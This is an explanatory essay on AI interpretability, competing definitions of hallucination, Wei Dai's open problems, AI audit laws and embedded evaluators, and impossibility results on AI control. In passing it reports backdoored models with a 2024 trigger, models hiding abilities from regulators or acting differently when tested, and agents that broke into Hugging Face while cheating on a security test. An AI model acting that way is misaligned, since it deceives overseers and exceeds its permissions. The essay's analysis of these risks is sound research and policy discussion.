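Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where a researcher can study an animal as organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the one true way to divide it up. A doctor treating a broken leg and a chemist designing a drug need different divisions. Williams and colleagues want to judge ways of dividing a network by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

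This changes how researchers should interpret feature splitting. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder might find a single feature for dates or separate features for birthdays, holidays and deadlines. For Williams and colleagues, these results may simply differ in their level of detail, like a map of a country and a map of one of its cities. Someone looking for the true features has to treat the difference as a fault in the method.

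On their view, explanations can still be wrong. For example, an experiment that changes a feature can disprove the claim that the feature affects the output. But if two divisions pass every such test and serve different purposes, researchers need not decide which is real.

### Prediction and control as the test

An engineer might go further and say that the dispute is pointless, because an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do and if changing the part it identifies changes the behaviour as expected.

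Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a philosophical argument about science in general to defend judging explanations by their success. Satellite navigation relies on predictions from the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle if those predictions were so accurate while the theory was far from true. Similarly, if an explanation correctly predicts a network's values at every layer, and still predicts correctly after researchers deliberately change those values, the best account of its success is that it is roughly right.

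This is enough for many purposes, because an engineer has no practical reason to choose between two explanations that agree about everything the engineer might do to a network. But an explanation's success so far covers only the cases people have tested. For example, "it writes secure code" accurately described the models with the planted 2024 trigger until a prompt mentioned that year. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that there are too many possible inputs to cover one by one, so an account based on behaviour alone must leave out some inputs or group different ones together.

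They also consider a person who gets a stock tip from an AI system with an excellent record. If the system might be trying to mislead, its past success is weak evidence that the tip is good, because a system with that aim could give good advice until the stakes were high enough. The person needs to know the reasons for the tip. Looking inside the model may help, but only if the resulting explanation also holds in the new situation.

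Some disputes remain even when researchers can predict what a model will do. Williams and colleagues imagine that researchers have found three circuits that make a model withhold information. The first makes it hide dangerous abilities from regulators, the second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures, and the third makes it decline to diagnose chest pain and send the user to emergency care. An engineer may be able to predict and switch off all three, but deciding to switch off only the first requires a judgement about who has a right to know what.

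Researchers need a definition of deception before they can call a circuit deceptive. Philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, but whether language models have intentions is disputed. A weaker definition would count a model as deceptive if it keeps giving answers that can be expected to mislead people, whatever happens inside it. Under that definition, however, researchers could no longer detect deception by examining a model's internals, which is the purpose of looking for deceptive circuits.

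Williams and colleagues describe how a dispute over what counts as a belief led to better experiments. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell showed that a probe could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and they called this extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that information counts as a belief only if it guides what the system does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and altered the internal activity to see whether the outputs changed accordingly. The dispute did not settle what a belief is, but it replaced a loose claim with one that an experiment could test.

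### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers can disagree about whether a statement is a hallucination even when they agree that it is true. Suppose a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who tests general knowledge might not, because it is true.

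Established usage supports more than one definition of "hallucination". Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the original text. Summarization researchers then applied it to any claim that the source doesn't support, even a true one. It later came to mean a false statement about the world.

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, uses a definition under which even a true answer counts as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it. By this definition, the model that guessed 730 unseen birthdays hallucinated every time, even on the two it got right, because nothing in its training data supported those answers either.

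In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), van Deemter examines how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions by systems that turn data into text. He proposes a synthesis based on logic, but says that limitations remain in all current thinking about hallucination.

We can use logic to check whether a claim follows from a set of facts, but people have to decide which facts belong in the set. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a sports report that puts a team's record at 18–4 when the data list five losses, which is a plain contradiction. But suppose the data list a match at Wembley and the report says it took place in London. That claim follows only if we add to the data the fact that Wembley is in London.

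Calling an error a hallucination implies that the system caused it, but the data may be wrong instead. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) describes a player who scored three goals in a match for which the data record only one. Even a system that reported the data perfectly would give the wrong number. A reader who knows how many goals the player scored can see the error, but can't tell from the report alone whether the system or the data caused it.

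Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions by asking evaluators to specify what counts as the truth, which part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A response is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under these rules. A claim that the rules leave undecided counts as unknown. The Holmes answer is a hallucination if the evaluator ranks the passage above real-world facts, but not if the ranking is reversed.

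This still leaves open whether one false claim makes a whole response a hallucination. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Jon Fosse as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature but adds that he is Swedish, although he is Norwegian. Liu and colleagues would count the whole response as a hallucination, because one of its claims is false. Annotators for the benchmark *HalluScore* (2026) instead label a response "no hallucination" if it is sound apart from some inaccurate information, and they record the false words separately.

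A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how much an error matters. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, considers a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, but the same error about the patient's wife probably makes little difference.

A hospital can still write a usable definition of hallucination. It could treat the recording of the consultation as the truth, count every claim that the recording contradicts, and give more weight to errors about the patient's symptoms. It could then compare the scores of two systems tested under these rules. The same definition would work poorly for a quiz about world capitals, so a company that claims to have cut hallucinations by 40 per cent tells its customers little unless it says which definition it used.

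### Wei Dai's list of open problems

Some questions are harder to settle by choosing a working definition. In 2025 the computer engineer Wei Dai listed the problems in AI risk that he had spent years trying to clarify for himself and others. Many are philosophical, including how to assign probabilities, how to make decisions, what morality is, and how philosophy makes progress.

Probability theory is on the list even though its mathematics is well established. Suppose one AI system offers another a bet on whether a certain digit of pi is even, and the digit is too far along for any computer to calculate. Standard probability theory gives every provable mathematical statement a probability of 1, so neither system can use it to decide how confident to be. One half seems sensible, but a general theory is needed to justify that answer and to work out how such uncertainty should affect a bargain.

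Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. In a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969, a clear box contains £1,000 and a closed box contains either £1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put £1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty otherwise.

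People who take only the closed box get £990,000 on average, while those who take both get £11,000. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gives £1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. Both sides accept these figures but disagree about whether a rational person should consider what a choice indicates or only what it causes, so playing the game a thousand times would not persuade either side.

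Metaethics asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true regardless of what people think. Dai argues that the answer matters for today's conflicts over AI. If everyone should ultimately arrive at the same values, these conflicts are mistakes that better arguments could in principle resolve. If people's values differ fundamentally, some of the conflicts are real, and somebody will have to compromise or lose. Dai thinks that, for the foreseeable future, nobody can be sure which is true.

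Metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, might help with all the other questions in this section. Mathematicians can check a proof, and physicists can compare a prediction with a measurement. Philosophers seem to make progress, for example by exposing a hidden assumption, but they have no comparable way to show that an answer is right.

This is one reason to doubt that the problems will be solved in time. AI is advancing quickly, while some of these questions have been open for centuries. Dai sees some hope in future AI advisers, but they would have to be good at philosophy, and he suspects that developers may not achieve that soon enough. He also worries that it is much easier to make a system appear good at philosophy than to make it good, and that the appearance would give people false confidence. Developers can check a model's answers in arithmetic, but philosophy has no agreed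 test, so a score there may only measure how persuasive the answers are.

Dai would therefore prefer to pause or stop the development of more powerful AI, and he sees improving AI's philosophical reasoning as part of a fallback plan. He thinks people will have to face these problems eventually, but would do better to wait until they understand philosophical reasoning more fully.

### Acting before the philosophy is settled

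One objection is that many of the problems can wait. If, after years of trying, nobody can describe how leaving a question open would lead to a disaster, the question probably isn't urgent. This objection is persuasive for the most remote items on Dai's list, such as whether our choices could influence universes far larger than our own. A safe AI system, or the people using it, could return to such questions later. The objection is less persuasive for metaethics, because a powerful system might act on a mistaken view of morality before anyone corrected it.

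Answers to these questions might also change little. A company under pressure from investors and rivals could ignore even a perfect theory of ethics if following it cost too much. If so, the main obstacle is institutional. The philosophy would still be needed, because a regulator who wanted to force the company to behave better would need some idea of what to require.

People often agree on a rule without agreeing on the philosophy behind it. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors could consider a patient dead once the brain had permanently stopped working, even if a ventilator kept the heart beating. Philosophers and theologians still argue about what death is, but doctors needed to know when they could switch off the ventilator, and most American states wrote a version of the standard into law. New Jersey makes an exception for people whose religion rejects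 the standard.

AI developers can settle many practical questions without resolving the philosophical ones behind them. They can agree that a chatbot should not help someone make a nerve agent, even if they disagree about whether objective moral truths exist. They can test whether a model hides its abilities from an examiner without deciding whether it has beliefs in the full human sense.

Such rules work best when people can see them fail and change them. A hospital that finds its definition of hallucination too lenient can tighten it. But if people gave an AI system lasting control over important decisions and could no longer correct it, they could not revise the moral rules they had given it.

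## Outside audits of AI developers

Auditors can check whether a company ran the safety tests it promised without settling what a belief is. Accountants have long checked companies' claims about their finances, and no theorem prevents outsiders from checking AI developers' claims about their models. But someone has to train the auditors, give them access and act on what they find. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

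### What Illinois requires

Illinois adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The law requires audits only of large developers. These are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A computer doing a billion calculations a second would take about three billion years to do that many. Smaller companies that train such models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents, but they do not need an auditor.

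The Act mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades human control. Hallucinations such as invented birthdays and court citations are therefore outside the Act's scope.

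Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Once a year, an auditor must check whether the developer has met these requirements and followed its own framework. The same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor therefore has some reason to examine both the developer's paperwork and its statements about its models.

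The main weakness is that developers write their own frameworks. Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that scores above 60 on a test of whether it can help make a nerve agent. If the company releases a model that scored 65, an auditor can establish that it broke its promise. But if the company had set the limit at 90, it could have released the same model and passed the audit. The Act requires developers to describe their thresholds but does not set any.

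The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay for the audit as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security from the copy.

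Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act. The first deadline is 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements about their ownership and contacts. A company that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share.

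### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors instead of developers. Under the version that CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, California must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if they have an interest that could reasonably impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

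The law does not itself require any developer to hire an auditor. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the law and SB 813, a California measure on independent organisations that assess AI systems, were a first step towards later audit requirements. The register does not have to exist until a year after the Illinois audits begin, and Illinois does not require its auditors to join one.

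Business groups objected that the register was premature. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a register without them would encourage audits of uneven quality. This is a good argument against treating registration as proof of competence, but a weaker one against conflict-of-interest rules, because a state doesn't need to know how to measure a model's safety to stop auditors from applying for jobs with their clients.

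### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord also leaves open the possibility of making these steps law.

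The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. A company that signed it and never hired an auditor would therefore break its promise without violating any new regulation. The clearest result so far came in November, when OpenAI announced outside assessments that it said supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

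### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside researchers have usually tested a model shortly before its release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine how developers train a model and what they knew about its faults. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure because in July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test.

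Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and has had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own money.

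On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect it if they did.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
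- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.
- Goodfire will use interpretability tools to monitor training and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships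 over time.

Apollo's terms for publication are better in one respect than those of an earlier trial. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information and that the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

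Altman has not yet kept his promise, but the four assessors can learn things that no outsider could learn from a finished chatbot. As thezvi notes, none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois audits will check that, but the auditors may never run a model.

### What auditors still lack

Trained auditors are scarce. Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and spent a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Auditors who depend on language models to read the evidence have to check their own work for hallucinations. More funding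 would pay for more auditors, but new ones also need time to gain experience. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks who would provide the funding.

Auditors' access is mainly a legal question, because developers have already shown that they can provide it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text. But they did so voluntarily and approved which private information METR could disclose. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work but does not mention running models or interviewing staff. METR's ideal is access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

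Developers worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals. Illinois addresses this by letting a company restrict auditors' notes and copies and require them to read documents on its premises. That is a reasonable compromise for written policies, but auditing millions of records of AI agents' actions would be harder without software and a way to save the results.

Employees also need to be able to speak to auditors safely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The Illinois Act protects employees responsible for safety risks who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The auditor is not on that list, but legislators could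 add it with a short amendment.

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed those for financial records. Developers and auditors could agree fairly soon on which records a company must keep, how many to sample and how to report anything the auditor could not examine. But they would need more research to develop a test that predicts how a model will behave in a new situation.

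Independence is harder to secure when developers choose their auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its Act among the large developers. Legislators could amend the law to fund audits the same way and have the state assign the auditors.

Enforcement also depends on the law. Developers who break a voluntary pledge face mainly bad publicity. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and developers need not adopt an auditor's recommendations. The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors, whereas California will be able to remove them from its register. States can sometimes act without an audit law. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one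 of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that sort job applications, mark exams or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

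Article 86 requires the organisation that used the system, such as a bank or an employer, to explain clearly what role the system played and give "the main elements of the decision taken". It does not require an account of every calculation or of how the system would treat anyone else, so the proof that no short explanation can cover everything a complex model does does not prevent organisations from complying.

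Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and explains that software scored the application, a loan officer followed the score, and two missed payments mattered most. This explanation leaves out almost everything about the model, but it could still satisfy Article 86 if it is true. The bank could test it by removing the missed payments from the application and running the software again. If the score barely changed, but rose sharply when the bank altered the applicant's postcode, the explanation was false and would not satisfy Article 86, however plausible it sounded.

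The EU's highest court has taken a similar view of an older right under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, because the customer could not understand it. It suggested that the company might instead give a partial explanation by describing how different personal data would have changed the result.

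Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems, and the new date for the systems described here is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading its original date may still stand. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the chapter with the later date. Anyone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would probably have to argue that it already applied. The older right is already in force, but it mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

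### Auditing what science cannot yet measure

Some researchers doubt that auditors have good enough tests to say anything reliable about a model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about behaviour outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says the results are less accurate for a system of several agents than for a single model. An auditor could easily have missed the planted 2024 trigger, for example. A mistaken certificate could be worse than none if it made customers less careful.

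The objection applies less to checking whether a company ran a test, reported the real score and gave someone the power to delay a release. An auditor can do this with records and interviews, without a theory of how the model works. Most of the Illinois audit consists of such checks. Auditors can use them to show that a company ignored a bad result, but not that the test was any good.

Drug regulators also make decisions about products that nobody fully understands. The United States approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. American law requires well-controlled studies showing that a drug has the effect its maker claims, but the maker does not have to explain how the drug works. Regulators can compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

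The history of drug regulation also suggests that institutions can act before the science matures. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, a decade before the British streptomycin trial that many historians consider the first modern randomised trial. In 1962 Congress also required well-controlled studies of whether drugs worked.

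The comparison with drug trials has limits. Unlike a pill, a language model may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers also have no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned, while doctors can agree on whether a patient survived. Developers replace their models so often that a yearly audit may describe one that is no longer in use.

American regulators can refuse to let a company sell a new drug if its evidence is poor. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that publishes the required information can release a model without anyone's approval, even if its tests are poor. Legislators could require approval for AI models too, but with today's tests the regulator might have to reject nearly everything or approve models on weak evidence.

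Regulators could begin by demanding evidence for narrower claims. Suppose a developer says that its monitoring software catches AI agents that try to open forbidden files. An auditor could plant 200 such attempts among ordinary records and count how many the software flags. If it flags 180, the catch rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The auditor does not need to know why an agent would open the files. But the result applies only to attempts like those planted, so the auditor would have to keep devising new tests as the agents changed.

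## What each kind of problem implies for research

A foundation that spends money on training auditors cannot spend the same money on finding circuits, so funders have to choose between problems. Researchers can respond to an impossibility theorem by changing the goal instead of dropping the problem, as they did after two well-known theorems, one about computer programs and one about fairness.

### Tools that prove programs stop

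Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Computer scientists have still built termination provers, which check whether a given program stops and may return "yes", "no" or "unknown". A "yes" or "no" should never be wrong, so developers improve these tools by reducing how often they return "unknown".

A common way to prove that a program stops is to look for a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. For example, a program might count down in hours and minutes. The minutes don't always fall, because they jump from 0 to 59 whenever the hours drop by one. But if the prover compares the hours first, and the minutes only when the hours are equal, the reading falls at every step. It can't go below zero, so the program must stop.

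For some very short programs, no known method can determine whether they always stop. One such program starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. Every number tried so far eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that every positive whole number does, so the right answer to whether the program always stops is "unknown" for now.

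An annual competition called SV-COMP measures how well such tools work. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the latest edition evaluated 61 tools for C programs on 36,402 tasks. In some tasks, the tool must determine whether a program always terminates, and in others, whether it ever produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, which is called an overflow. No tool can do either correctly for every program. A programmer could add an overflow as the last step of any program, so a perfect overflow detector would also reveal which programs terminate.

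PROTON, from Tata Consultancy Services, won the termination category in both SV-COMP's *13th Competition on Software Verification* (2024) and its *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026). UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, came second both times and won the 2026 competition overall. UAutomizer scored 8,130 out of a possible 9,310 points on one set of 6,232 overflow tasks, but only 664 out of 13,578 on a set of 6,789 tasks that involve checking whether a program can reach a particular error. Turing's theorem can't explain the low score, because another tool, VeriAbsL, scored 11,788 on the same tasks.

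The competition's scoring also discourages guessing. A correct proof that a program is free of a fault earns two points, and a correct report of a fault earns one. "Unknown" earns nothing, a false alarm loses 16 points and a wrong proof loses 32. A tool therefore gains from answering only if it is more than 94 per cent likely to be right. Infer, a bug-finding tool that the organisers ran without its developers' support, scored −75,263 on the overflow tasks, so it must have got at least 2,352 of them wrong. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to penalise errors in the same way, though they tested much smaller penalties.

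Provers can also be faulty. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reports results from another contest, in which tools try to determine whether rewriting a string of letters by given rules always stops. For example, replacing *ab* with *ba* always stops, because the letters eventually run out of places to move, while replacing *a* with *ab* never stops if the string contains an *a*. One tool, MnM, found 131 new proofs for problems that a researcher had submitted in 2025. But on 16 new examples designed to run forever without repeating, the tools gave answers for at most five, and one of those answers was a faulty proof from AProVE.

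A faulty proof does less damage if a separate program checks it. The software verification competition SV-COMP asks tools for a witness, which is evidence that other software can check. For example, a tool can show that a program may run for ever by supplying an input that keeps it running. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tests language models on the termination tasks from the 2025 competition and also requires machine-checkable evidence. Tasks of this kind are promising for systems that hallucinate, because a checker can reject an invented proof however plausible it sounds.

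### Choosing between definitions of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups, and both sets of figures could be correct.

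Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) explained why in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions that a fair score might have to meet:

- It is calibrated in each group, so that 60 per cent of the people with a score of 60 per cent reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

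They proved that no score can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, which here is the share of people who reoffend. The table gives an invented example with 100 people in each group and two possible scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 35 | 20 |
| People with a score of 60 per cent | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
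| People with a score of 10 per cent | 50, of whom 5 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Average score of people who reoffend | 52.9% | 40% |
| Average score of people who do not | 25.4% | 15% |

The scores are calibrated in both groups, but people in group A who will never reoffend have higher scores, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

Adjusting the scores can't remove the conflict. Calibrated scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so any amount by which reoffenders' scores fall short of 100 per cent is added to non-reoffenders' scores. In group B, each reoffender's shortfall is spread over four non-reoffenders, while in group A it is spread over fewer than two. If reoffenders had the same average score in both groups, non-reoffenders would therefore have a higher average in group A than in group B. The difference disappears only if prediction is perfect, because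 then there is no shortfall.

A court could decide that the two groups should have equal rates of false alarms. At present, 31 per cent of non-reoffenders in group A have the high score (20 of 65), compared with 10 per cent in group B (8 of 80). To equalize them, the court could give the high score to about 18 more people in group B, but then only 36 per cent of that group's high scorers would reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in group A. Or it could give the low score to 34 of the 50 high scorers in group A, about 20 of whom will reoffend.

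Computer scientists can calculate how much harm each option does and to whom, but they have no special authority to choose between the options. That decision belongs to legislators and courts, who are accountable for it. Research can still make the trade-off smaller. If better predictions raised the average score of reoffenders to 90 per cent in both groups, the averages for non-reoffenders would be 5.4 and 2.5 per cent, a much smaller gap. Better data might also change the measured base rates, because arrest records are an imperfect guide to who committed a crime.

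### Proof of solvability before investment

Turing, Kleinberg and their colleagues could prove their theorems because they had stated exactly what a solution would have to do. Nobody has given a generally accepted statement of this kind for the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) defines the problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He objects that researchers work on it without proof that a solution exists. In computer science, he says, researchers normally rule out that a problem is unsolvable before investing resources in it.

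Yampolskiy is right that people should check for a known impossibility result. A programmer whose client orders a perfect halting detector should refuse the job. But where no such result is known, research usually starts without a proof that the problem can or can't be solved. Mathematicians worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years without knowing whether a proof existed, until Andrew Wiles found one.

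Trying to solve a problem is also one of the main ways to discover that it is unsolvable. David Hilbert wanted a proof that mathematics is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel was working on part of that programme when he found the theorems showing that Hilbert's goal was unattainable in its original form. If researchers had to prove a problem solvable before working on it, this discovery might have been delayed.

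Yampolskiy quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers. Yudkowsky points out that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so one success would refute it. He adds that when he called something impossible, he only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that he had a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the control problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time.

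Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense, and he concludes that the control problem has no solution. He focuses on its hardest version, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled such a system should also work for simpler ones. But failure in the hardest case leaves the easier cases open. He accepts that engineers can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that solving simple versions of the problem may produce useful methods.

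Yampolskiy's main reason for dismissing partial solutions is that, when human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Humanity either survives or does not, but the probability of survival can have any value between 0 and 1, and partial solutions can raise it. If a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the total risk over a century is about 63 per cent. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent reduces the total to about 10 per cent. His point has some force, because even the lower yearly risk would add up to a very large one over several thousand years. The reduction would still be extremely valuable, and it would give people more time to find a better method.

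The case for partial solutions is much simpler for hallucination. Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice made errors much rarer, and it did not require first proving that errors could be eliminated.

An online essay, *The Control Problem*, draws a more modest conclusion from Yampolskiy's argument. It notes that the funder Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on technical research that assumed a solution exists, and proposes spending a few million on the possibility that there isn't one. This is a reasonable hedge. Impossibility theorems are useful even to optimists because they identify the assumption that has to change for a solution to be possible.

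The essay compares safe AI to a perpetual motion machine, but its example of a database spread over several computers is more encouraging. When the connection between the computers fails, the database can't guarantee both that it will respond to every request and that its answers will be up to date. Engineers who accept this limit can still choose which guarantee to give up. A bank may prefer its system to refuse withdrawals until the connection returns, while an online shop may prefer to accept every order and correct the occasional duplicate later.

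The essay also admits that an impossibility proof about AI would need exact definitions of "control", "general AI" and "stay safe". Such definitions are hard to agree on, and a proof would apply only to systems that fit them. Much of the work needed to prove the problem unsolvable is therefore also needed to solve it.

### Problems that leaders already recognise

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that even a successful project could do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it, such as a model that helps terrorists on request. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until such a problem appears to be solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may allow a release while it remains unsolved. Solving a legible problem could therefore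 lead to the release of a system that still has illegible ones.

Dai therefore argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay powerful AI, which then arrives sooner and leaves researchers less time for the illegible problems. So work on legible problems may have little value, or do more harm than good. He thinks the most important task is to explain illegible problems to decision-makers. This would be almost as good as solving them, because leaders would have a reason to wait. A direct solution might go unused if nobody in charge understood why it was needed.

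Dai's examples of illegible problems are mostly the philosophical ones on his list, such as metaethics. He left them out of the original essay because readers who did not recognise a problem as real would dismiss it and get distracted from the general argument. The omission makes the argument hard to test, as several readers complained.

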